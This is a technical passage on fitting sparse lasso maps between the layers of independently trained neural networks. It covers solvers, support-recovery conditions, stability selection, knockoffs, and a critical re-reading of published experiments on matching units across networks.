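Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, built the widely used package glmnet around this update. The package solves the lasso for a series of penalties, called a path. The path starts at the smallest λ for which every weight is zero, then by default goes through 100 values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, down to a thousandth of the first. Each solution is the starting point, or warm start, for the next, and because neighbouring solutions are similar, each one needs only a few passes. Friedman and colleagues found cases where computing the whole path down to a small λ was faster than solving for that λ alone.

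Coordinate descent solvers also save time by skipping most of the zero weights. After one pass through all the weights, they update only the non-zero ones until those settle, then make another full pass to check whether any others should enter. They compute entries of AᵀA only as needed, calculating and storing a source unit's products with all the other units when that unit first enters the map. This makes coordinate descent practical for some problems where the full matrix would be too large.

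A path is useful for interpretation as well as speed. It contains the sparse maps needed to plot accuracy against the number of source units, and it gives the order in which source units enter the map, although this order depends on how the units are scaled.

Coordinate descent is still competitive. Raff and Holt (2026), in *Simpler Methods Work Better for L1 Penalized Logistic Models and Large Datasets*, compared solvers for L1-penalised classification, including datasets with millions of predictors. An older coordinate-descent program, LIBLINEAR, was the fastest and most reliable overall. They argue that developers had mostly tested newer solvers with penalties so strong that they kept only about 100 predictors out of millions, and that many of these solvers became slow or failed at the weaker penalties people use in practice. These results are for a different loss, but published timings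 for lasso solvers may be similarly misleading for a map that needs many source units.

### Stochastic updates for large layers

Coordinate descent makes its updates in sequence, so it gains little from a graphics processor (GPU), which is fast at doing many calculations at once. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) developed an alternative, GLM-SAGA, in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They wanted to replace the last layer of an image classifier, which computes a score for each class from 2,048 features, with a sparse layer that people could inspect.

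GLM-SAGA estimates the gradient from a small random batch of samples and then applies soft-thresholding. A batch gradient is noisy even at the solution, so with a fixed step size the weights would never quite settle. GLM-SAGA reduces the noise by remembering the gradient each sample gave the last time it was used. At each step, it:

1. computes the average gradient over the current batch;
2. subtracts the average of the stored gradients for the same samples;
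3. adds the average of the stored gradients over the whole dataset;
4. takes a gradient step with the result, applies the threshold, and updates the stored gradients.

The two corrections cancel on average. As the weights converge, each sample's new gradient approaches its stored one, so the noise shrinks and the step size can stay fixed.

Storing a full gradient for every sample would take too much memory. But in a linear model, a sample's gradient for one output is a single number, such as the residual, multiplied by the sample's activation vector, so GLM-SAGA stores only that number for each sample and output. The GLM-SAGA software uses an elastic net penalty and fits the model at 100 penalty strengths, starting each fit from the previous solution, as glmnet does.

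Wong and colleagues timed both programs on features from a ResNet-50 image classifier. With 1,000 examples, glmnet took 2 minutes and GLM-SAGA took 9. With 50,000 examples, glmnet took 776 minutes and GLM-SAGA took 33. GLM-SAGA also fitted a path for the full ImageNet dataset of a million examples in about six hours. Its advantage came partly from hardware, since it ran on a GPU and glmnet ran on a six-core processor.

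For a lasso map with squared error and a few thousand source units, using G and H is usually better. GLM-SAGA stores a table as large as B itself, which would have 14.5 billion entries for the 96-channel layer above. GLM-SAGA is more useful when G would be too large to store or the loss isn't squared error.

### Why SGD and Adam rarely give exact zeros

Many researchers fit sparse maps with the optimisers they use to train networks. They add λΣ|m_ij| to the loss and run stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight. This rarely produces exact zeros.

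The first is overshooting. The derivative of λ|m| is λ or −λ, however small m is, so with step size s the penalty moves a weight by sλ at every step. A weight closer to zero than that jumps to the other side. Kumar (2024), in *GD doesn't make the cut*, shows this with the penalty as the only term in the loss, so that the correct answer is zero. With a step size of 0.01, λ = 1 and a starting weight of 0.5053, gradient descent ends up alternating between 0.0053 and −0.0047. With λ = 100 it alternates between 0.5053 and −0.4947, so the stronger penalty leaves a much larger weight. Kumar proves that, with a random starting point and a fixed step size, gradient descent has probability 0 of ever reaching exactly zero. Reducing the step size over time shrinks the remaining weights but doesn't usually make them zero.

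The second problem is that a weight doesn't stay at zero even if it starts there. Automatic differentiation software normally sets the derivative of |m| to 0 at m = 0, which removes the penalty that should hold the weight there. In the two-source example at λ = 0.7, the solution is (0.1, 0) and the second unit's residual correlation is 0.65. Since this is below λ, the second weight should stay at zero. But a gradient step of size 0.1 from this solution applies no penalty to that weight and moves it to 0.065. Raff and Holt avoid this by moving a zero weight only if its residual correlation is larger than λ.

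A common remedy is to set small weights to zero after training. Csiszárik and colleagues, for example, used a cut-off of 10⁻⁴ before calculating sparsity. The reported sparsity depends partly on the cut-off. Suppose 95% of a map's weights should be zero, but SGD leaves them spread evenly between −10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁴, and the other weights are much larger. A cut-off of 10⁻⁴ gives a sparsity of 95%, but a cut-off of 10⁻⁵ gives only 9.5%.

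The learning rate and λ also affect the result, because they determine how far the weights overshoot. Kumar trained the image classifier VGG16 with an L1 penalty on all its weights and a fixed learning rate. Under SGD with λ = 2, fewer than 0.2% of the weights ended up below 10⁻⁵ in magnitude, compared with more than 90% when the penalty was at least 1,000 times weaker. Comparing the sparsity of these two runs would misleadingly suggest that weaker penalties produce sparser networks. The final total weight also differed substantially between SGD, Adam and RMSProp.

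For direct matching, running ISTA or coordinate descent from the SGD weights until they converge gives the exact lasso solution, so no cut-off is needed. A researcher can also check any proposed map by computing H − GM and measuring how far its entries violate the optimality conditions. If only the trained weights are available, it helps to report sparsity at several cut-offs, along with the R² after removing the small weights. The cut-off should apply to standardised units, since a tiny weight on a source unit with very large activations can still have a large effect.

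Task-loss matching needs gradients from the target network, but it can still apply soft-thresholding after each gradient step. *Compressed Learning of Deep Neural Networks for OpenCL-Capable Embedded Systems* (2019) recommends this for training sparse networks, and it gives exact zeros. Kumar objects that the usual convergence guarantees assume a smooth loss, which many networks don't have, so the weights may be sparse without being optimal. In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2022) instead replace each weight with a product of two numbers and penalise their squares. This has the same minimum as the L1 penalty but is differentiable everywhere, so ordinary SGD can approach it without the overshooting the L1 term causes. The weights usually only approach zero, so counting the nonzero ones still requires a cut-off.

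### Local minima in direct and task-loss matching

Direct matching with an L1 penalty is a convex problem, because both the squared error and the penalty are convex in M. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum, so the starting weights don't affect how good the final solution is. If G is invertible, the solution is unique, and two researchers with the same activations, scaling and λ should get the same map. If they don't, at least one of their runs hasn't converged.

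A linear map fitted by squared error has no poor local minima. Yet according to Csiszárik and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that their linear maps could get stuck in them, even without the L1 penalty, and so limited their experiments to the shallowest layers. Slow convergence seems a more likely explanation for the difficulty, since strongly correlated units can make gradient descent almost stop long before it reaches the solution. If so, a better solver might have made the deeper layers usable.

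Task-loss matching isn't convex, because the mapped activations pass through the target network's nonlinear layers. Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitching layers from 50 random and 50 least-squares starting points. Some random starts led to poor local minima, while the least-squares starts consistently worked well.

They also tested weighted averages of pairs of successful maps trained from different random starts. In a convex problem, any average of two solutions is also a solution. The averages performed about as well as the original maps on most layers of their ten-layer network, but not on the first three. Two task-loss maps can therefore perform equally well even when averages of them perform much worse, and the two maps may use different source units. Anyone interpreting the support of such a map should train it from several starting points and check which source units appear each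 time.

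## When the selected source dimensions are the right ones

Even an exact lasso solution can select the wrong source units. To define "wrong", suppose that a target unit really is a sparse combination of source units:

b = Am* + noise,

where most entries of m* are zero and the noise is unrelated to the source units. The true support is the set of units with non-zero weights in m*. For two real networks this is at best an approximation. A least-squares map fitted to unlimited data would probably have few weights of exactly zero. But if the lasso can go wrong when a short true list exists, it deserves even less trust when one exists only approximately.

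### The irrepresentable condition

Take a source unit outside the true support and predict it by least squares from the units inside. Reverse the sign of any coefficient whose unit has a negative weight in m*, then add up the coefficients. The irrepresentable condition requires this total to lie strictly between −1 and 1 for every unit outside the true support. In symbols, with G = AᵀA/n and T for the true support,

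|G_iT (G_TT)⁻¹ sign(m*_T)| < 1 for every unit i outside T.

Here G_TT contains the covariances among the true source units, and G_iT contains their covariances with unit i.

Zhao and Yu (2006) show in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* that this condition almost exactly determines whether the lasso can reliably select the right source dimensions. If the number of source units is fixed and every total stays below 1 in absolute value by some margin, a suitable choice of λ recovers the support, with the correct signs, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. If some total is 1 or more in absolute value, the probability doesn't approach 1, even if the researcher picks the best λ after seeing the data.

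The cause is shrinkage. If there is no noise and the lasso has kept exactly the right units, its optimality conditions still leave each of them with a residual correlation of λ or −λ, so the residual contains part of their signal. A similar unit outside the support will correlate with that leftover signal, and its residual correlation is λ times the total in the condition. If the total is above 1, the residual correlation is above λ and the unit has to enter the map. Changing λ doesn't help, because the leftover signal scales with it.

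The condition only prevents false inclusions. As *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) points out, avoiding omissions also requires the true weights to be large enough that the penalty does not set them to zero.

### A failure with three units

Let the target be x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated source units with unit variance. A third unit, x₃, also has unit variance and has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. The true weights are (1, 1, 0). Predicting x₃ from x₁ and x₂ gives coefficients of 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, so the condition fails.

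The covariances with the target are 1, 1 and 1.2, so x₃ enters first, at λ = 1.2. While it is alone its weight is 1.2 − λ, and the residual correlation of each true unit is

1 − 0.6(1.2 − λ) = 0.28 + 0.6λ.

This stays below λ until λ falls to 0.7. Between 0.7 and 1.2, then, the lasso selects only the one unit that isn't in the true support. Below 0.7 all three units are in the map, with weights

m₁ = m₂ = 1 − 10λ/7 and m₃ = 5λ/7.

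| λ | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Weight of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No positive λ gives the correct support, even though there is no noise and the covariances are exact. The L1 penalty shifts weight onto x₃ because a weight of 1 on x₃ changes the prediction about as much as weights of 0.6 on each of the other two dimensions, which have a combined L1 norm of 1.2.

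The signs of the true weights matter as well as the correlations. If the target were x₁ − x₂, the two coefficients would cancel and x₃ would never enter. Zhao and Yu simulated a similar case with 1,000 samples and coefficients of 2/3. With true weights of 2 and 3, the lasso selected the irrelevant predictor first and never dropped it, but with weights of −2 and 3, the lasso excluded it at a suitable λ.

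The false weight in the example vanishes as λ approaches zero. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) shows more generally that the lasso's weights can converge to the true ones even when the condition fails and the support is wrong. A researcher with many more samples than source units can therefore simply fit the map by least squares instead and remove the small weights. Zhao and Yu note that this finds the right support given enough data, and in their large-sample simulations the lasso was no better at selecting the support. The adaptive lasso relies on the same idea.

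### How often the condition holds

If s source units are in the true support, the condition is guaranteed to hold when every correlation between source units is below 1/(2s − 1) in absolute value. For five true units the limit is 0.11, which a layer with hundreds of units is unlikely to meet. The condition also holds for many correlation patterns that exceed this limit. For example, if all source units have the same positive correlation with one another, it holds however high that correlation is, though the margin can be tiny.

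Zhao and Yu also drew random covariance matrices and counted how many met the condition, assuming positive true weights.

| Source units | One eighth in the true support | One quarter in the true support |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 72.7% |
| 32 | 83.1% | 22.3% |
| 128 | 43.0% | under 1% |
| 256 | 19.5% | 0% |

Real activations don't have random covariances, so these percentages don't carry over to neural networks. The trend is still discouraging for wide layers, unless each target unit depends on very few source units.

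Researchers can't check the condition directly because it depends on the unknown support, but they can test how the lasso behaves on a particular layer by simulating the target. They construct the target from a few chosen source units with known weights, add noise, fit the lasso, and count how often it selects the chosen units. Because the source activations are real, the test preserves the layer's correlations.

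### How many samples the lasso needs

With independent source units, the irrepresentable condition isn't an obstacle and the main question is the number of samples. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, found that for independent, normally distributed source units the answer is about

n = 2s · ln(p − s) + s + 1,

where ln is the natural logarithm. As the problem grows, the chance of recovering the support tends to 1 if n is above this threshold by any fixed proportion, and to 0 if it is below by any fixed proportion. Success also requires a suitable λ and true weights that aren't too small.

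The threshold is about 90 samples for five true units among 4,096, and about 880 samples for 50. The number of candidate units has little effect because it appears only inside the logarithm.

Researchers can usually collect far more activations than this. The theorem assumes independent samples, and neighbouring tokens or image positions are not independent, but even with one sample per document, a thousand documents would exceed both thresholds. So when activations are plentiful, the usual obstacle to finding the right source units is correlation between those units, which more data won't remove.

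### False discoveries early on the path

Sample size matters more when the true support is large. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, simulated 1,000 independent predictors and 1,010 samples. Of the predictors, 200 had a true weight of 4 and the rest had zero, and the noise had unit variance. Ranking the predictors by the size of their least-squares weights put all 200 true ones on top. But over 100 simulations, the lasso had selected on average only 32 true predictors when the first false one entered. By the time it had selected all 200, about 15% of its selections were false.

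Su and colleagues prove that no λ gives both few false discoveries and few omissions when the true predictors make up a fixed fraction of all predictors and the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of predictors. This holds even with no noise and arbitrarily large true weights.

Shrinkage also explains why irrelevant predictors enter the map. It leaves some of the selected predictors' signal in the residual, where it acts like noise, and some irrelevant predictors correlate with it by chance. With s true predictors in the map, an irrelevant predictor's correlation with the residual has a typical size of λ√(s/(n − s)). In the simulation this is about 0.5λ, so if the correlation is normally distributed, it exceeds λ in magnitude about 4.4% of the time. We would therefore expect about 35 of the 800 irrelevant predictors to enter, making up 15% of the final list, which matches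 the simulated average.

The result is consistent with Wainwright's threshold, which is about 2,900 samples for this problem. With 50,000 independent samples, the typical residual correlation would fall to 0.06λ and false entries of this kind would practically disappear. They are therefore a more serious concern for datasets with a few hundred inputs than for maps between two networks that can process any number of images.

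### Near-duplicate units

When two source units are almost copies, tiny differences in the data decide which one the lasso selects. Suppose that two units with unit variance correlate at 0.98 and have the same true covariance with the target, 0.8. In one sample the covariances might come out as 0.802 and 0.798. The first unit enters at λ = 0.802. The second enters only when

λ = 0.802 − (0.802 − 0.798)/(1 − 0.98) = 0.602.

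For every λ between these values, the list contains the first unit and omits the second. In another sample the covariances might be reversed, and the list would contain only the second. A gap of 0.004 between the covariances is ordinary sampling error with 1,000 inputs. At a correlation of 0.98, the range of λ is 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 times as wide as that gap. At a correlation of 0.5, it would be only twice as wide.

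Keeping only one unit barely reduces prediction accuracy, since either unit alone explains 64% of the target's variance and both together explain 65%. Researchers therefore can't tell from held-out R² that the choice was arbitrary. If the two units respond to slightly different things, someone who examines only the selected one may describe the target unit differently depending on the sample.

### Stability selection

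A natural check is to refit the map on different parts of the data and see which source units keep appearing. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Draw half of the samples at random.
2. Fit the lasso over a range of λ and record the selected source units at each value.
3. Repeat about 100 times with new random halves.
4. For each source unit and each λ, calculate the proportion of halves in which the lasso selected it.
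5. Keep the units whose highest proportion reaches a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

If the lasso selects k units on average over the whole range of λ, the expected number of false selections is at most

k² / ((2π − 1)p).

With 4,096 source units and a threshold of 0.9, a range of λ that selects about 57 units on average limits the expected number of false selections to one per target unit.

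The bound assumes independent samples, so each half should consist of whole images or documents. It also assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant units are exchangeable, meaning roughly that the lasso is equally likely to select any of them. Neural activations will usually violate exchangeability, because the lasso is much more likely to select an irrelevant unit if it resembles a relevant one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the bound on two biological datasets with artificial targets, and it held up well even though exchangeability probably failed there too. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) describes a refinement by Shah and Samworth, which also fits the lasso to the other half of each split and has stronger guarantees when λ is fixed.

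Stability selection removes units that the lasso selects by chance, but not units that it wrongly selects every time. In the three-unit example, the lasso would select x₃ in practically every half of the data, so plain stability selection would keep it. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's remedy is the randomised lasso, which also varies the penalty on each unit at random. Suppose each unit's penalty is λ or 2λ with equal probability. At small λ, x₁ and x₂ are always in the map. The map leaves out x₃ if its penalty is 2λ and at least one of the others has a penalty of λ, which happens in three of the eight combinations. The randomised lasso therefore selects x₃ 62.5% of the time, so a threshold of 0.9 removes it.

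The improvement can be large on real data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann took expression data for 4,088 genes from 115 bacterial samples and shuffled the data for all but six genes, so that the shuffled genes couldn't be relevant. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. With the randomised lasso, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled one.

Near-duplicates can cause the opposite error. If about half of the fits select one unit and the rest select its near-duplicate, a high threshold discards both, along with the signal they share. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest also counting how often at least one member of a related group is selected. For activations, this means first grouping highly correlated source units, then reporting that the target depends on the group.

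### Knockoffs

Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, give each source unit an artificial competitor, called a knockoff. The method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of selected units that are irrelevant. It has three steps:

1. **Build the knockoffs.** Each knockoff has the same correlations with all the other source units as the original does, but correlates as little as possible with the original itself. The construction doesn't use the target.
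2. **Let them compete.** Fit the lasso path with all the originals and knockoffs together. For each pair, record the larger of the two values of λ at which they enter. Make this score positive if the original entered first and negative if the knockoff did.
3. **Choose a cut-off.** Find the smallest t for which (1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) is no more than the desired rate, such as 10%. Keep the units with scores of at least t.

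An irrelevant unit is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of knockoffs that outscore their originals by a wide margin therefore estimates how many irrelevant originals outscore their knockoffs by as much. If the margin passes the cut-off for 50 originals and four knockoffs, the estimated share of irrelevant units among those 50 originals is (1 + 4)/50 = 10%.

The guarantee holds whenever there are more samples than source units, and it doesn't depend on the irrepresentable condition. In the three-unit example, the knockoff of x₃ has the same correlations with x₁ and x₂ as x₃ does, so the lasso is just as likely to select the knockoff as x₃.

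Barber and Candès assume a linear model with independent, normally distributed noise. This assumption will often fail for a map between networks, because the part of the target that the map misses may depend nonlinearly on the source.

The method also has little power when only a few source units matter. Even with no knockoff wins, the ratio in step 3 is at least 1 divided by the number of selected units, so at a rate of 10% the method selects either at least ten units or none. A target unit with five true source units would usually get an empty list. Without the added 1, the method can return shorter lists, but it controls only a more lenient version of the rate.

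Near-duplicates also reduce the power of the knockoff method. If two units have a correlation of ρ and the construction treats them alike, each knockoff must correlate with its original by at least 2ρ − 1. For ρ = 0.98 this minimum is 0.96, so the knockoff scores higher almost as often as the original does, even if the original is relevant. The method then tends to select neither unit, which avoids an arbitrary choice but gives no more information about which unit matters.

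### Weights and activation patterns

Finding the true support doesn't show what the selected units represent. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example. Let f be a feature and d an unrelated distractor. Source unit 1 is f + d, source unit 2 is d, and the target is f. The exact map subtracts the second unit from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Both units belong to the true support, but the second is uncorrelated with the target and serves only to cancel the distractor.

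The lasso delays this cancellation but does not prevent it. With the unscaled units, unit 2 enters the model when λ falls below 1/3, and at λ = 0.1 the weights are (0.8, −0.7). A researcher who looked up what activates unit 2 would find images containing the distractor, and might wrongly conclude that the target responds to it.

A zero weight can be equally misleading. In the three-unit example, the correct weight of x₃ is zero, yet x₃ is the best single predictor of the target. It explains 72% of the variance alone, compared with 50% each for x₁ and x₂.

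Haufe and colleagues recommend converting weights into an activation pattern, which measures how strongly each source unit reflects the predicted signal. For one target unit with weights m, the pattern is

Gm / (mᵀGm),

the covariance of each source unit with the prediction, divided by the prediction's variance. In the distractor example the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly identifies unit 1 as the only one that carries the feature. In the three-unit example the true weights (1, 1, 0) give a pattern of (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), so x₃ has the largest entry.

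Sparse weights don't guarantee a sparse pattern, Gm. The lasso's optimality conditions keep each source unit's covariance with the residual within λ of zero, so each entry of Gm is within λ of that unit's covariance with the target. If many source units covary with the target, the pattern will be dense even if few weights are nonzero.

Haufe and colleagues tested both measures on simulated 64-channel recordings containing a signal of interest, a stronger distractor and noise. The weights of an L1-penalised classifier correlated at 0.65 with the signal's true pattern. The weights were large and negative in one corner where only the distractor was present. Patterns calculated from the fitted weights correlated at 0.96 or more with the true pattern.

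Weights specify how to combine the source units to reconstruct the target, while patterns show which source units contain the reconstructed signal. A researcher using a sparse map to interpret a target unit should report both, because a source unit with a large weight and a pattern entry near zero is probably cancelling unwanted signal from other source units.

Neither measure is evidence of causal use. The two networks process the same images separately, so deleting a source unit would change nothing in the target network. A source unit may also predict the target well even if the later layers of its own network don't use it, and a unit with zero weight may be essential to those layers. To test whether a network uses a unit, a researcher has to change the unit's activation and observe the network's behaviour.

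## Sparse maps between independently trained networks

Li and colleagues tested whether networks with the same architecture learn the same features when they start from different random weights. They trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All four were based on AlexNet, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected ones. The original AlexNet split some layers in two to fit on two GPUs. Li and colleagues removed the split so that any grouping of units would come from training. Each network's top choice was the correct label for between 58.65% and 58.84% of validation images.

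### One-to-one matching

They first matched single units, pairing each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it most strongly. Some pairs were nearly identical, but 17% of conv1 units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. That proportion rose to 37% in conv2, 63% in conv3 and 92% in conv4, then fell to 75% in conv5. Matching by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave similar results in the layers they compared.

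A unit with no counterpart might represent something only its own network has learned, or something the other network spreads over several units. Li and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one network uses six units and another uses five to span the same subspace of human faces. One-to-one matching would pair the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one. A sparse map can help tell these cases apart because it can combine several source units.

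### Mapping layers at six penalties

Li and colleagues fitted each map as a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same weights at every image position. M is therefore a square matrix with one row and one column per channel, from 96 × 96 in conv1 to 384 × 384 in conv3 and conv4. They used activations taken after the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. They normalised the channels so that each had mean zero and the same standard deviation, and each layer had a total variance of 1. They trained the maps by SGD, and the table gives the prediction errors after 4,500 steps.

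| Penalty | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 0.372 | 0.434 | 0.478 | 0.484 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.169 | 0.368 | 0.427 | 0.470 | 0.478 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.162 | 0.337 | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.439 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.172 | 0.392 | 0.462 | 0.477 | 0.436 |
| 10⁻² | 0.484 | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.489 | 0.478 |
| 10⁻¹ | 0.517 | 0.514 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.477 |

A penalty of 10⁻³ raised the error from 0.170 to 0.172 in conv1 and from 0.372 to 0.392 in conv2. Li and colleagues concluded that one or a few source units are enough to predict each target unit in these layers.

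The conv1 evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The map that averaged 4.7 source units per target unit used a penalty of 10⁻²·⁶, about 2.5 times as strong as 10⁻³, and its error of 0.235 was 38% higher than the dense map's. They give no count for conv1 at 10⁻³, so we don't know how many source units a conv1 map needs to match the dense map's accuracy. The conv2 average of 2.5 source units comes from the map at 10⁻³.

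The same nominal penalty is also stronger in wider layers, although Li and colleagues expected their normalisation to make the penalties roughly comparable. In a layer with more channels, each target unit contributes a smaller share of the total error, while the penalty on each weight stays the same. If their loss halves the squared error, as the standard one in their software does, multiplying a penalty by the number of channels gives the λ for units with unit variance. A penalty of 10⁻³ then corresponds to a λ of 0.10 in conv1, 0.26 in conv2 and 0.38 in conv3 and conv4. The conv1 map with 4.7 source units had a λ of 0.24, so the two maps they chose to interpret had almost the same effective penalty.

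A λ of about 0.25 is high. It excludes any source unit whose correlation with the residual is below 0.25, and it shrinks the weights of the others considerably. If the source units in conv1 were uncorrelated, the shrinkage would leave an extra 0.24² ≈ 0.06 of the target unit's variance unexplained for every source unit in the map.

### How much of the target the maps explained

The errors are easier to interpret as R². At a penalty of 10⁻¹, λ is far above 1 in every layer, and since no correlation can exceed 1, all weights in the exact lasso solution are zero. The bottom row of the table should therefore be close to the error from predicting each target unit's average. It is about 0.5 in every layer, as we would expect if the loss is half of a total variance of 1. Dividing each of the other errors by the bottom-row error for the same layer, then subtracting the result from 1, gives an approximate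 R² for each map.

We can also estimate how well a single source unit would predict each target unit. In the code that Li and colleagues published, the average correlation when each unit must have a different partner is 0.66 in conv1, 0.51 in conv2, 0.45 in conv3, 0.34 in conv4 and 0.38 in conv5. If a map uses only the matched unit, its R² is the average squared correlation, which is at least the square of the average correlation.

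| Layer | R² from one matched source unit | R² of the dense map | R² of the best penalised map |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | at least 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| conv2 | at least 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| conv3 | at least 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| conv4 | at least 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| conv5 | at least 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

In conv1, the sparse map that uses an average of 4.7 source units per target unit has an R² of about 0.55, compared with 0.67 for the dense map. Shrinkage alone could explain a gap this large if a typical target unit depended on two uncorrelated source units, so refitting the selected units without the penalty might have supported the paper's conclusion better than the reported figures do.

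The conv2 result is less impressive because the map with 2.5 source units has an R² of only about 0.24. A single matched source unit with an unshrunk weight would do at least as well. Both the sparse and dense maps fit poorly, and the sparse one is only slightly less accurate.

In conv3, conv4 and conv5, the dense maps did worse than a single matched unit would have done, although they could use every source unit in the layer. Slow convergence is again a more likely explanation than overfitting. Even if SGD processed only one new image per step, it would have used 4,500 images with 169 positions each to fit at most 384 weights per target unit. Li and colleagues didn't fully understand the poor performance and drew no strong conclusions about these layers. The errors in these layers are therefore not evidence that the networks represent different things.

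Poor convergence would also explain why, in every layer in the first table, the error is lower with a penalty of 10⁻⁴ than with no penalty. This can't happen on the training data if both fits have converged, because the unpenalised map minimises the error. It can happen on held-out data, where a mild penalty reduces overfitting. The paper doesn't specify which data the errors come from, and the code doesn't settle it. It prints the last "val loss" in the log as "training loss", and a sample log in a comment has identical training and validation losses at step 0.

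With this much data, though, overfitting is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.478 to 0.423 in conv4. A better guess is that the L1 penalty removed noise left over from the random starting weights. In the sample log, the loss at step 0 is 1.016, about twice the error of a map with all its weights at zero, so the starting weights must have added about as much noise as there was signal to predict. SGD removes this noise slowly when the source units are correlated, and the penalty speeds up the removal.

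The comparison between sparse and dense maps is therefore unreliable in all five layers. A converged dense map would have had a lower error than the one in the table, though how much lower is unknown, so sparsity may reduce accuracy more than Li and colleagues thought.

### Local and distributed codes

Li and colleagues used the results to address an old debate about whether networks store information in single units or spread it over many. They distinguish three kinds of code:

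- **Local:** units match one-to-one across networks, which suggests that each is important or independent enough for different networks to relearn it.
- **Slightly distributed:** units have no single match, but a sparse map predicts them well.
- **Fully distributed:** only a dense map works, and individual units are just arbitrary axes for a large subspace.

They concluded that conv1 and conv2 use a mixture of local and slightly distributed codes. The evidence for some local coding is good because it comes from correlations between pairs of units, not from the fitted maps. The evidence for a slightly distributed code is reasonable in conv1 and weak in conv2, where the sparse map explains little. They didn't run a rotation control, so we can't tell how much of the sparsity depends on the original axes and how much comes from the strong penalty.

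The counts of source units also depend on a cut-off, because SGD rarely produces exact zeros. The paper counts "significantly non-zero weights". In one example in the code, Li and colleagues kept source units whose absolute weight was more than 100 times the median weight in the map. Three source units passed, with weights of 0.352, 0.265 and 0.008. All the source units have the same standard deviation, so the third contributes almost nothing compared with the other two. If the average of 4.7 comes from a similar rule, it may include many negligible weights.

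### Clustering the map

A sparse map gives a separate list of source units for each target unit, but doesn't directly identify groups of units that span matching subspaces. To find such groups, Li and colleagues clustered the units of both networks together. They built a similarity matrix in which the similarity between a unit in one network and a unit in the other was the size of the weight connecting them. The similarity between two different units in the same network was zero. The algorithm then did the following:

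1. Merge the two units or clusters with the highest similarity.
2. Define the similarity between clusters as the average over all pairs of units, one from each cluster.
3. Repeat until there is only one cluster.

In conv1, most of the smallest clusters contained one unit from each network. Li and colleagues interpreted these as pairs of units that best predict each other. Slightly larger clusters appeared to contain small shared subspaces, as in two illustrated examples with four units from each network.

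The pairs are less informative than they seem, because the algorithm would pair units from different networks given almost any map. Different units in the same network have a similarity of zero, so any two single units that merge because of a non-zero weight must come from different networks. The algorithm would also produce a complete tree of clusters from any map, and Li and colleagues didn't compare their tree with a baseline, such as a tree from a map with shuffled weights.

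The similarity matrix also uses the same weights in both directions. A sparse map from the first network to the second doesn't guarantee a sparse map back, as the chain of overlapping pairs in the first section showed. Li and colleagues mention that a separately fitted reverse map could replace the transposed one. To confirm that two groups span matching subspaces, a researcher would need to fit maps between just those groups in both directions and check that both have a high R².

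Li and colleagues also tried spectral clustering, which finds groups of strongly connected units, using the correlations within and between the networks instead of the lasso weights. One group in conv2 contained four units from the first network and three from the second, all of which responded to green objects. Spectral clustering doesn't tend to drop near-duplicates as the lasso does, so its results are useful independent evidence that networks can use different numbers of units for similar features. The conclusion that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the basis vectors that span them didn't originally depend on the sparse map. It already appears in the abstract of a shorter workshop version of the paper, which lists only one-to-one matching and spectral clustering as its methods.

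### Sparse maps as stitching layers

Csiszárik and colleagues tested whether sparse maps preserve what the target network does. They trained copies of Tiny-10, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They then stitched pairs of copies together with L1-penalised maps, using both direct matching and task-loss matching, and measured relative accuracy, which is the stitched network's accuracy as a proportion of the target network's.

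They trained five maps per method at each of ten penalty strengths, from 0 to 10⁴. The task-loss maps started from the least-squares solution. Sparsity is the proportion of zeros in a map after their 10⁻⁴ cut-off.

Relative accuracy dropped sharply at around 80–90% sparsity with direct matching, but fell much more gradually with task-loss matching. Csiszárik and colleagues concluded that some sparse alignment is possible, but that the relationship between two representations is "typically not of a combinatorial nature". In other words, pairing up units, or small sets of units, misses much of the relationship.

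The number of source units that 80–90% sparsity leaves per target unit depends on the layer's width. Tiny-10's layers have 16, 32 or 64 channels. The average is 1.6 to 3.2 source units in a 16-channel layer and 6.4 to 12.8 in a 64-channel layer. A perfect one-to-one map would be 94% sparse in the narrowest layers and 98% sparse in the widest, so the results are good evidence against one-to-one correspondence. They are weaker evidence against small groups, especially in the narrow layers, where accuracy fell only once about two or three source units were left per target unit.

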